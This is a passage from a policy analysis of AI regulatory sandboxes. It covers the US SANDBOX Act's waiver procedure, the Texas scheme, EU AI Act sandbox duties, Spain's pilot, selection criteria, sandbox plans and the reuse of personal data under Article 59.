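A start-up that would have to pay for the injury should buy the check, since it costs €30,000 and saves €48,000. With immunity, the start-up has less reason to buy it, because the savings go to someone else. The authority could make the check compulsory, but only if it knew the check existed, and the start-up usually understands its own software better than the authority does.

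The scholars' main example does not support immunity either. They point to the sandbox run by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, where participants were highly satisfied. But that office can offer only advice and some reassurance about its own enforcement, and people keep their legal right to compensation. Its record suggests that firms will join a sandbox even if it doesn't grant immunity. Truby and his co-authors concede that their approach draws on financial technology and may need more research before wider use in AI.

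Public money would be a fairer way to encourage valuable tests. A government could subsidise participants' insurance or pay into a compensation fund, so that taxpayers, who share in the benefits, also share the cost. The start-up should still pay part of each claim so that it has a reason to be careful.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would waive federal rules while keeping consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced it in September 2025. It would put the program under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and is not a regulator.

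A company could ask to be excused from almost any federal regulation or official guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write. For example, a lender might want to use a credit model that is too complex to explain. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax a federal regulation that requires lenders to tell people why they were refused credit.

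In its application, the lender would name the regulation it wants waived and explain why it needs the waiver. It would describe the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plans for reducing those risks, and argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. Making its own business more efficient would count as a benefit. The lender would not have to explain what the test is meant to find out.

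OSTP's director would have 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the regulation. The agency would consult businesses and technical experts, then weigh the benefits against the risks of economic damage, unfair or deceptive practices, and harm to health and safety. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so a wrongly refused loan might not count. Discrimination and loss of privacy would count only if they also fell into one of these three categories.

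The agency would have 90 days to decide and could request 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. If the agency would approve the waiver with better safeguards, it would have to recommend them, and the lender would get 60 days to revise its application.

A waiver would take effect only after the lender signed an agreement with the director and the agency that listed the waived rules and the safeguards. The waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each, to a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the lender had broken the agreement and failed to correct the violation.

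During that time the lender would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. It would also have to file regular reports and publish a warning that the product was under test and might not work as intended. If it broke the agreement, the director would give it at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver. The bill does not expressly let the director revoke the waiver of a company that keeps to its agreement but whose product proves dangerous. The EU AI Act lets an authority suspend the test in that situation. An American agency would need to write a similar condition into the agreement.

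The lender might gain less than it hoped, because the program could not waive statutes and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles people to a statement of reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Waivers would be more useful where the obstacle exists only in a regulation.

Injured people could still sue, but a waiver might weaken their case. American courts often treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, and a company with a waiver could argue that it had broken no rule. The bill protects consumer claims only for actual damages and equitable remedies, such as a court order to stop a practice, and does not mention punitive damages.

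### The White House's part

If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP. Its director would have 60 days to decide whether the company had addressed the agency's concerns and could approve the application against the agency's wishes. Competent authorities in the EU have no comparable way to override another regulator's decision.

The director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request. Kraus points out that if the agency refused, OSTP could appeal and then rule on its own appeal. Once the waiver existed, other companies could apply to use it. Courts could review agency decisions, renewals and revocations, but by then a product might already be in use.

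Each year the director would also send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend. Congress could approve the changes by simple majorities under a procedure that avoids the Senate's usual delays. In principle this is regulatory learning, but the director could recommend repealing a regulation "for any reason", even if no one had tested what happened without it.

### Support, objections and the bill's prospects

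Cruz argues that AI developers should be able to test and launch products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" in the way, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Some federal rules fit AI badly, such as those that assume a human driver. But Kraus argues that self-driving cars may need new standards rather than none, and that the bill does nothing to favour adapting a rule over removing it.

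The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the bill qualified support in September 2025. It likes that the bill is broad in scope, because companies use AI in every sector, and that it doesn't favor one kind of AI over another. It also values having a standing procedure for relaxing rules quickly in an emergency. It cites a World Bank survey as evidence that sandboxes improve regulation. Half of the regulators with sandboxes said they had revised their rules as a result. That is encouraging, but the regulators were reporting on their own schemes, and the survey does not show whether the new rules were better.

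The Cato Institute nevertheless wants substantial changes. The bill provides no money for OSTP or the agencies to assess applications and monitor tests, and an overworked agency that missed its deadline would be presumed to have no objection. The institute also warns that a president could favour chosen firms for up to ten years and use waivers to get around Congress. If the privileges became large enough, competitors might have to join to survive. The institute suggests limits on the scope and length of waivers, adequate resources, and a way to veto approvals and refusals.

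Progressive groups share some of these worries but oppose the bill. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, objects that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, found no apparent limit on how many rules a company could include in one application. The WGA, the screenwriters' union, argues in an opposition letter that ten years is far longer than any pilot project could need.

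Statutes, state laws and private rights to sue would remain, so the report's title overstates this deregulation by calling it "unfettered". The objection to the bill's breadth is much stronger. A regulatory sandbox should test something and then end. The SANDBOX Act would let a company serve the public for ten years without saying what it hoped to learn and without any limit on customer numbers. Shorter waivers, a mandatory test plan and an end to OSTP's power to overrule agencies would answer much of the criticism while still letting companies challenge outdated rules.

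Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the SANDBOX Act "treats Americans as test subjects". The right to sue only partly answers this criticism. Clinical trial participants normally consent beforehand, whereas a company under the Act could publish its warning on a website that the people affected never visit.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act*, a bill tracker, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

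### The Texas sandbox

Texas has a sandbox law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the program. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, with an extension for good cause, and must report every quarter. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a state law that the program has waived. Utah instead negotiates a separate relief agreement with each company.

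The Texas limit is much shorter than the SANDBOX Act's ten years. Texas also excludes some conduct from any waiver. The Texas Act bans developing AI intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and a company that breaks this ban can face prosecution even while it is in the sandbox. The SANDBOX Act has no equivalent list of AI practices that must stay illegal, although criminal law still applies unless a waiver expressly covers the offence.

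Texas waivers, like Utah's, do not affect federal law, and a federal waiver would not affect Texas law. A company restricted by both state and federal law would need relief from each government, though the SANDBOX Act would let it submit a joint application.

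## Setting up an authority that can run the sandbox

Whatever relief the law allows, the authority running a sandbox has to judge applications, monitor the tests and stop any that are dangerous. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already knew its industry when it built its sandbox. The EU AI Act gives member states a harder job, because their sandboxes may have to cover anything from recruitment software to systems that help run a power grid. In May 2026, 21 months after the Act came into force, only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox.

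### Who has to set up what

Article 57 of the Act requires every member state to have at least one nationwide AI regulatory sandbox. EU law also allows several other kinds.

| Sandbox | Who sets it up | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| National | Each member state's competent authorities | Yes, by 2 August 2027 |
| Joint | Authorities from two or more member states | No, but it can take the place of a national one |
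| Regional or local | Authorities within a member state | No, and it comes on top of the national one |
| For EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor | No |
| EU-level | The European Commission's AI Office | No |

A state can also join a sandbox that already exists, as long as its own firms get equivalent coverage.

In July 2026, the AI Office gained the power to open a sandbox. Marcelin explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Commission wanted this sandbox for AI systems under its own supervision. Those are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a model that can do many kinds of task. The proposal also covered AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model would therefore qualify, while a start-up that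 builds recruitment software on another company's model would normally go to a national sandbox.

National authorities carry most of the cost. The EU AI Act requires them to offer broad access and "keep up with the demand for participation". Small firms and start-ups get priority and take part for free, although Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) notes that an authority may recover exceptional costs. A popular sandbox therefore needs more staff but doesn't earn much more in fees. Each authority must also report every year to the AI Office on incidents, good practice and lessons learned.

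### Why the deadline moved

The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended the deadline to 2 August 2027. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal in May 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave its final approval at the end of June, about five weeks before the original deadline.

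Most states were going to miss the deadline. They had to choose an authority, hire specialists and often pass a law, and they had to start before they knew what the EU would require of the result. The Act leaves the detailed procedures to an implementing regulation, and the Commission published a draft of it only in December 2025. The draft's recitals sensibly justify common rules as a way "to avoid fragmentation across the Union", but by then the states furthest ahead had already designed their own schemes. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), was still commenting on the draft in March.

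Technical standards were late as well. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards, detailed specifications that a provider can follow to show it meets the Act's requirements. Ahern expected this work to run into 2026 and leave sandbox staff little or no time to learn the standards. Officials would have had to advise firms on compliance before the standards were finished.

The extra year helps with the paperwork more than with recruitment. An authority can copy a finished procedure in weeks but may need much longer to find engineers who can examine a credit-scoring model and are willing to work for a regulator.

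### One working sandbox, or two

Ahern's survey of the member states in mid-2025 is the most detailed count. As Marcelin summarises it, Spain had a sandbox running, five states were actively preparing one, four had said they would, and 16 had not published detailed plans. These figures cover only 26 of the 27 member states. The number of working sandboxes had not changed by May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

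The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted differently and described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The sources probably disagree about what counts as a sandbox. Denmark's scheme began by advising AI projects on data protection law, and only Spain had built its pilot around the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Some governments may have waited for the Commission's rules to avoid redoing work, so a late start does not prove that a state is doing badly. But a state that had no public plan in 2025 and waits until 2027 will have no experience of its own when the duty takes effect.

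### Spain's pilot

Spain and the Commission conceived the pilot in 2022. A royal decree gave it a legal basis in 2023, and the government invited applications from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Testing began on 3 April 2025. Even Spain, the quickest member state, took nearly three years to get from the idea to the first test, whereas the Act had originally given all member states two years.

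The government received 44 applications and chose 12. It scored applicants partly on how innovative or technically complex their product was, which made up 20% of the mark, and tried to cover as many high-risk uses as it could. Ahern's account of the participants includes:

- a tool for assessing credit ratings and solvency
- a system that transcribes emergency communications
- a digital age check and a facial recognition system
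- software that compares job applications with the requirements of the post
- a system that matches freelancers with business projects
- two systems related to critical infrastructure.

Spain has made a single new agency, AESIA, responsible for supervising AI, including the sandbox. The pilot also includes the national data protection agency and the agency for medicines and medical devices, so participants with questions about health data can ask the regulators who enforce the rules on it.

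In the sandbox, participants work on the requirements they must meet under the Act before they can sell a high-risk system. A provider needs a risk management process, a quality management system and technical documentation that an assessor can follow. For the recruitment software, this might mean recording where the training data came from, checking whether the system marks down women or older applicants, and deciding when a recruiter must review its ranking. The authorities give feedback while the firm can still change the product.

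Spain planned from the start to turn this work into technical guides for other firms and a report on best practice. AESIA published its guidelines in December 2025, eight months after testing began. Marcelin credits the pilot with making them possible. The guidelines are probably the pilot's most useful product so far, because they also reach the 32 applicants who did not get in and the many firms that never applied. CybeRights (2026) argues in a policy note that AI sandboxes will deliver their promised benefits only if authorities design them as "learning infrastructures", and Spain comes closest to that.

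Because the chosen projects were so different, officials learned a little about many uses of AI but had few chances to compare similar products. If the only solvency tool's decisions were hard to explain, officials could not easily tell whether the fault lay in the tool, the firm or the Act's requirements. A later group made up entirely of recruitment or credit systems would make it easier to tell.

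### Rehearsals in Germany and across Europe

On its page *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications, lists a pilot project that simulates an AI sandbox. It also lists its part in a pilot of EUSAiR, a European project.

A simulation lets officials practise before their decisions have consequences. They can take a product through an application, draft a sandbox plan and see which other regulators they need. They may discover that two offices each expected the other to check the training data. But a simulation reveals little about demand for the sandbox, or about how frankly a firm will describe its faults to an authority that can later punish it.

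EUSAiR (EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI) is a two-year project, funded by the EU's Digital Europe programme, that works with the AI Office. It develops common frameworks for national sandboxes, trains authorities in technical and legal matters, and encourages them to work together. Its pilots matter most for states that are starting late, because those states could adopt a procedure others have already tried. However, the project cannot settle what the AI Act means, and national authorities remain responsible for their own decisions.

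### Finding the people

Ahern groups the difficulties into capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. Capacity depends mostly on staff. To supervise the facial recognition system in the Spanish pilot, for example, an authority needs an engineer who can measure error rates for different groups of people, a lawyer who knows the rules on biometric data, and somebody who can judge how being stopped by the police by mistake would affect a person. Supervising the solvency tool requires different experts. An authority without the right experts may lose the trust of participants, who have little reason to explain their model to officials who cannot understand the explanation.

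To run their sandboxes, some member states have created a central AI agency, others rely on their data protection authority, and others coordinate several existing regulators. The Czech government gave the task to its standards agency. A data protection authority understands people's rights but may know little about machinery, while a standards agency knows how to test products but may have no experience of discrimination. According to Ahern, one advantage of the Czech arrangement is that a standards body is less likely to give sandbox participants advice that contradicts the standards.

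An authority can get some technical help from outside. The EU's four testing facilities for AI will receive more than €220 million from the Commission and member states over five years. Over 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs also offer firms advice, training and a chance to try technology before investing in it. Under the Act, authorities should direct participants to these services where relevant. A testing facility can measure how often a system fails, but officials still need to know enough to choose the test and decide whether the failure rate is acceptable.

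Spain admitted 27% of applicants to its sandbox, so it would have needed almost four times as many places to take them all. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable, but an authority that must keep up with demand cannot rely on that. Ahern points out that an ordinary advice service can help far more firms than a sandbox, and more quickly. A small authority would do well to answer simple questions through such a service and keep the sandbox for products that need a supervised test.

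### Several regulators, one product

The AI Act does not suspend the powers of other regulators. If a bank tests a credit model in the sandbox, the data protection authority can still investigate its use of personal data, an equality body can look into discrimination, and a consumer authority can challenge the terms of the loan. Each applies its own law, so their demands may conflict. The equality body might check for bias by asking for data on applicants' ethnic origin, which the data protection authority would want to restrict.

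Article 57 requires authorities to use whatever discretion they have to support innovation. Ahern finds the wording unclear and notes that it guarantees nothing. A regulator may lack discretion over the relevant rule, or may see the risk differently.

The authority in charge should bring in the other regulators before it accepts a project. They need to agree on who answers which question, how quickly, and what happens if two answers conflict. Spain made this easier by including two of the most important regulators from the beginning.

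### Whether firms will come

Joining a sandbox is voluntary, and firms have other ways to prepare for the market. Once harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them will have its system legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, which a sandbox cannot offer. Small firms with quick questions can ask the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission planned as a source of free advice in every EU language. Private companies also sell test environments that regulators do not monitor.

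The Act also lets some providers run real-world tests outside a sandbox under set conditions. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission's proposal to amend the Act would extend this option to more high-risk systems, including AI in products already covered by EU safety law. This would be convenient for manufacturers but would remove one of their reasons to apply to a sandbox.

Firms have reasons to stay away, too. A participant may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors, and those officials may find serious faults and suspend the test. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising to keep business plans, intellectual property and trade secrets permanently confidential. An authority that makes this promise has to write its public guides carefully, because with only one solvency tool in the group, readers could easily guess which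 firm's problem a guide describes.

A sandbox offers some things that are hard to get elsewhere. Article 59 of the Act lets certain projects in the public interest reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions on security, sharing and deletion. Ahern reports a view that these conditions may be too burdensome to attract many firms. She expects more benefit from early contact with regulators, especially for providers who worry about missing a risk that an authority would later call foreseeable. Luxembourg wants to go a little further by giving participants an "assurance of compliance", while leaving formal certification to the independent bodies that carry it out.

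Spain's 44 applications suggest that demand exists, at least for the first sandbox of its kind. The greater danger may be that large companies don't apply. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that such companies may rely on their own lawyers and testers instead. If so, regulators will learn mostly from start-ups and see little of the systems that affect the most people.

### Shopping for a lenient sandbox

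A company that wants to sell across the EU can choose which country's authority to go to for help, which allows regulatory arbitrage. For example, one authority might ask a recruitment firm to test its software for bias against women, older applicants, disabled people and ethnic minorities, while another asks only for a test for bias against women. The second sandbox would be cheaper and quicker, and a government that wants to attract AI companies may even welcome a reputation for lighter testing.

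The firm would leave with an exit report that authorities in other countries must take "positively into account", but they do not have to accept its conclusions. A sceptical authority could ask for the missing tests, so the firm would have gained little by going to a lenient one. Because the report is not binding, sandboxes are less attractive, but arbitrage can also do less damage.

Arbitrage between AI Act sandboxes is still only a prediction, since just one is open and firms cannot yet choose between them. Ahern bases the warning on earlier experience, including how unevenly national authorities have applied the EU's data protection law. The prediction is plausible, but a firm may also choose a country because its staff speak the language, it has customers there or it trusts the officials. To detect arbitrage, researchers will need to compare what authorities demanded of similar products,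 not just count where firms applied.

Honest disagreements may cause more trouble than deliberate leniency. Two careful authorities could disagree about whether a tool is high-risk, and a start-up that followed one authority's advice might then have to rebuild its product for the other country.

### Recognition, templates and shared sandboxes

Ahern wants national sandboxes firmly coordinated by the Commission and the AI Board, on which all member states have a seat, rather than a single European sandbox. She points to Article 58, under which the Commission's common rules should ensure that taking part in a sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

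This mutual recognition would let a firm rely on one exit report in 27 countries. That would make a sandbox more useful to honest firms, but also to firms that had picked the most lenient authority. Recognition therefore has to rest on common minimum tests, or it will reward firms for choosing a lenient authority, which the EU wants to prevent.

Common templates are an easy place to start. If every exit report includes the version of the model the authority saw, the groups the firm tested and the faults that remained, an official in another country can quickly see what is missing. But a template cannot make two officials equally strict. The AI Board could check whether authorities apply the same standards by giving several of them the same fictional case and comparing their answers. EUSAiR's pilots would be a good place to do this.

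Joint sandboxes address both staffing and interpretation. Three small countries could share a team of engineers that none of them could afford alone, and a firm would get one reading of the AI Act for all three markets. The partners would still have to agree on who pays, who can stop a test and which national laws apply. A recruitment tool, for example, might face three sets of employment law. Reaching that agreement is probably still easier for small states than building three complete authorities.

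### The Council's recommendation

The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Council announced member states' agreement on a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. Under the recommendation, states should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidentiality and a strategy for bringing the product to market after the test. States should also have procedures for suspending or ending experiments that fail or could cause harm.

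For cross-border sandboxes, the Council expects agreements on how to allow the experiment, how to divide responsibility between authorities and which legal arrangements apply. It also encourages joint guidance on evaluation and asks governments to keep the administrative burden low.

The recommendation may affect AI sandboxes only indirectly. The Commission proposed it in September as a framework for areas "not yet covered by EU legislation", according to the press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). The AI Act already has its own rules on sandboxes. The Council's statement says that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, but a recommendation cannot set aside an EU regulation such as the AI Act. For example, a country could use the recommendation as a model for exempting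 a delivery robot from a national traffic rule, but the AI Act would still apply to the robot's software.

A recommendation is not binding, so the Commission cannot take a government to court for ignoring it. National courts must take recommendations into account when they interpret related law, but this seldom decides a case. The main effect is likely to come from governments and authorities copying what the recommendation sets out. A ministry drafting a sandbox law can start from an agreed list, and two authorities planning a joint test have a starting point for their agreement.

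Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the proposal "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The idea is attractive because tests in several countries could show which rules are needlessly obstructive, but the Commission offered little evidence that it will work. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, according to the Dutch government's summary in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

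Experience with financial sandboxes suggests that many governments will adopt the idea voluntarily but build different things under the same name. The EU never harmonised financial sandboxes, yet Ahern knew of 19 member states that had one in 2024. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026), which separates supervised live testing from advice services and general exemptions, finds only 11 in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Council's plan for joint guidance on evaluation could therefore matter more than its list of principles, if authorities publish results in a form others can compare.

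## Selecting participants and agreeing the sandbox plan

The states that designed their AI sandboxes early had to guess what the EU would require. The Commission settled most of those requirements on 10 November 2026, when it adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which governs how authorities choose participants, supervise them and report on the results. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its articles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the draft from December 2025, sets out the procedure article by article. The adopted recitals broadly follow the draft but change several details, so applicants should check the final articles before relying on the draft.

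Suppose a start-up with 12 employees has built software that reads CVs for customer service jobs and ranks the applicants. Employers would read only the top half and reject everyone else. (All numbers for this start-up, its rival and its test are illustrative.) The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so the start-up has good reason to want a regulator's help before it sells the software.

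### Who can apply and what it costs

Under the draft, any current or prospective provider, public or private, can apply, either alone or with an organisation that would use the system. The system must not yet be on the market or in use, unless the provider is about to modify it substantially. The start-up qualifies because it has no customers. If three employers already used the tool, the start-up could still apply to test a new underlying model, but probably not a new screen layout. It would benefit from applying jointly with an employer, because it will need recruiters for the test.

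A company with no office or branch in the EU can also apply, but the draft requires it to pay a fee and appoint a representative in the EU who takes legal responsibility for its participation.

Small firms pay only exceptional costs, which the draft defines as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. For example, the authority pays an outside laboratory's €8,000 bill for examining the tool if the plan includes that examination, but the start-up could have to pay if nobody thought of it until the third month. Under the adopted recitals, authorities should warn small firms of such costs in advance, and the same terms apply to public bodies. Other participants may have to pay the actual cost of the authority's services.

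### The five selection criteria

Eligible applicants then compete for places. Under the draft, authorities must consider at least five things: whether the applicant needs the sandbox, how much regulators could learn, how much the public would benefit, how mature and economically viable the proposal is, and how innovative the system is.

The adopted recitals explain these criteria. An applicant may need the sandbox because a legal requirement is unclear or hard to meet, or because it has nowhere to test. The start-up, for example, doesn't know what human oversight the Act requires when recruiters never open half of the applications. Regulators would learn more from answering that question if many other recruitment firms had the same problem. Public benefit can include a contribution to European competitiveness, so this criterion is fairly easy to meet.

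Using a familiar technology in a new field can qualify as innovation, and so can a new way of complying with the law or protecting people's rights. The start-up uses an ordinary model, but it has built a check that flags when the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which could qualify.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected to the viability criterion. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, dated 6 March 2026, pointed out that the AI Act contains no such test and that authorities might find it "complex or even impossible" to apply. The objection is sound, because officials who can examine a ranking model have no particular skill in predicting whether a company will find customers. The adopted recitals discuss a proposal's maturity but don't mention its economic viability.

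The EDPS also wanted authorities to consider the test's objectives, and which other regulators it would need, before choosing a project. Otherwise an authority could admit a start-up and then discover that it lacked the staff for the planned test. The adopted recitals include neither point among the criteria, but they allow authorities to add reasonable and proportionate criteria of their own, and these two would be good additions.

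### Decision, priority and appeal

Article 58 of the AI Act requires the authority to decide within three months of the application. The draft then requires the two sides to agree on a sandbox plan "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. A start-up with enough savings for eight months could wait three months for a decision and negotiate for another three, so it should ask for a target date for the plan.

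Small firms have priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. Neither the draft nor the adopted recitals explain how priority works. An authority could reserve places for small firms, prefer them when scores are equal, or consider their applications first. These methods can produce quite different groups of participants, so the authority should announce which it will use before applications open.

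Rejected applicants can appeal, unlike applicants to the British financial sandbox. According to Europalov, they can appeal against a decision on eligibility or the outcome of the selection, and they have the right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons. The reasons are probably more useful to a small firm than the appeal, because the firm could run out of money before the appeal ends. If a start-up is told that it had no plan for measuring errors among older applicants, rather than just that it is "insufficiently mature", it can fix the problem and apply again.

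### How selection can favour insiders

An authority that wants its first sandbox to look successful has an incentive to choose firms that are sure to finish. These firms tend to have good lawyers and a nearly compliant product, so they need the sandbox least. Well-connected firms also hear about a call for applications sooner and know what officials look for. Spain's call opened just before the new year and lasted about five weeks, so a firm that knew about it in advance could have prepared its application before the call opened.

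There is little evidence yet on how strong these effects are, because few AI sandboxes have selected participants. Marcelin raises a related concern that early-stage projects may not get the same support as late-stage ones.

The published criteria help, but the result depends on their weights, which the draft does not set. Suppose the start-up competes with an established vendor that has a compliance department and a finished product, and officials score both from 0 to 5.

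| Criterion | Start-up | Established vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the sandbox | 5 | 1 |
| Regulatory learning | 4 | 2 |
| Public benefit | 3 | 3 |
| Maturity | 2 | 5 |
| Innovation | 3 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 17 | 15 |
| Total if maturity counts double | 19 | 20 |

The start-up wins if the criteria are weighted equally but loses if maturity counts double. The authority should therefore publish the weights before it reads the applications. Otherwise it could choose weights that favour its preferred applicant and still cite a published list of criteria.

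The criteria of need and regulatory learning do the most to counter this bias, because a firm that already complies has little need of supervision and officials learn little from watching it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies a similar idea when it treats a large compliance team as a weakness in an application. The maturity criterion reinforces the bias, but it is still useful for excluding firms without a working prototype, which would waste a place. A minimum standard would do this better than extra points for polish.

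Under the adopted recitals, authorities should also apply the AI Board's form templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary. Under the draft, they were only asked to take the templates into account. A common form helps firms that cannot afford a consultant. However, the recitals let authorities justify additional criteria by citing national strategies and priorities, which a government could use to favour a company it already supports. The main protection against this is the duty to give reasons, which only works if a rejected firm asks for them.

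### What the sandbox plan must contain

Once the start-up has a place in the sandbox, it negotiates the plan that will govern its test. The draft lists seven elements that every plan must include, and a vague entry under any of them can cause problems later.

The plan has to identify the applicant and the AI system. A description as broad as "an AI recruitment tool" would cover almost anything the start-up installed, including a new model that nobody had examined. It might also hide something unlawful. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so officials need to know whether a tool that "assesses video interviews" infers emotions from job candidates' faces.

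The timeline must include an end date because the draft lets the two sides agree on an extension until 30 days before that date. If the plan says "about six months", they cannot work out that deadline.

The plan then sets out the objectives and the scope of the activities. The objectives should be framed as questions that could have unwelcome answers. If the objective is to "improve fairness in hiring", the test cannot fail, because any result can be described as an improvement on something.

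The plan must also list the legal requirements that the sandbox will cover. If it lists only "the AI Act", the start-up may believe that officials have approved its cybersecurity when they looked only at bias. Under the draft, participants remain responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise.

The sandbox plan must state whether the system processes personal data and whether the data protection authority needs to be involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considered this not detailed enough and recommended that the plan also set out the categories of data, how the participant may use them and the safeguards for the people concerned. For example, a CV can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a trade union post. If the plan lists only "CV data", the participant could train its model on all of these without breaching the plan.

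Risk safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents are compulsory only where necessary and appropriate to the likely risks. They nearly always will be for a high-risk system. The procedure should name the person who reports, the official who receives the report and the deadline. Otherwise, a recruiter who notices that the tool has ranked every applicant over 60 at the bottom might tell the employer, who might assume the start-up already knows.

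A project that includes real-world testing needs a separate plan for that testing. If the plan for a hiring system does not say how the employer may use its ranking of applicants, a busy recruiter may immediately start using the ranking to reject people.

The EU AI Act defines a sandbox plan as a document that also describes the methodology, but none of the seven elements in the draft's list requires the participant to state how many cases it will test or what error rate would count as failure. The list is a minimum, so an authority can and should add these requirements. The adopted recitals add that the plan should describe the support the authority will give, which protects a start-up if the authority provides less than it promised.

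Two other rules in the draft make careful wording important. The participant has to mark confidential information in the plan as well as it can, and officials may presume they can disclose the rest. If the start-up forgets to mark its method for detecting career breaks, a competitor may read about it in the published findings. The plan can change only if both sides agree, so neither can loosen a threshold on its own once the results look bad.

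The EDPS noted that the draft used three overlapping phrases for the conditions that bind a participant: terms and conditions of participation, general terms and conditions, and the "participation conditions and parameters" in the plan. The overlap matters because a participant that breaches the conditions can lose its place in the sandbox and its protection from fines. Attaching a single list of binding conditions to the plan would reduce disputes.

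### Reusing personal data under Article 59

The start-up has access to 20,000 old job applications from an employer and would like to test the tool on them. The applicants sent their CVs to get a job, however, and European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a new purpose. Article 59 of the AI Act relaxes this restriction inside a sandbox for lawfully collected data, but only for projects that meet all of its conditions:

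- The system must safeguard a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services.
- The provider must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must be unable to do the job.
- The provider must watch for high risks to the people concerned and be able to reduce them promptly or stop the processing.
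- The data must stay in a separate, protected environment under the provider's control, open only to authorised people.
- The provider may share the original data only as data protection law allows, and may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it.
- The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, or limit their data protection rights.
- The provider must protect the data and delete them when its participation ends or the retention period expires.
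- The provider must normally keep logs of the processing throughout its participation, and must keep a full description of how it trained and tested the system, along with the results.
- The competent authority must publish a short summary of the project on its website, leaving out sensitive law enforcement data.

The start-up fails the first condition because ranking applicants for private employers is not on the list. A public employment service matching jobseekers with vacancies would have a better case under public services. Even then, it could use the old records only to develop and test its system, not to decide which jobseekers to invite to an interview.

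The EDPS warned that projects outside Article 59 still need a valid legal basis under data protection law, and asked the Commission to say so in a recital. The adopted recitals do not include this. The requirement still applies, but a small firm could easily assume that when an authority admits its project to the sandbox, it also approves the firm's use of data.

The start-up's simplest solution is to pay volunteers who consent to the use of their CVs in the test. Consent from actual applicants would be doubtful, since people who want a job may not feel free to refuse. The volunteers' CVs will be less varied than those of actual applicants, and perhaps tidier, so the plan should record this as a limitation. Information about disabilities and ethnic origin needs stronger protection than information about age and sex. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data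 to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it does not create a new legal basis for any other use of the 20,000 applications.

### What the data protection authority does

The amended Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission's rules to cover how data protection authorities take part in sandboxes and supervise them. A data protection authority took part in Germany's rehearsal from the start. The digital ministry of the state of Hesse ran this pilot jointly with the federal network regulator and the federal data protection commissioner (Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, 2026).

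For the recruitment test, the data protection authority should read the consent form, ask who can open the CVs and check that the start-up can delete them before the first volunteer sends anything. Sandboxes run by data protection authorities examine these questions in more depth. The competent authority is mainly responsible for judging whether an error rate is acceptable, with advice from an equality body.

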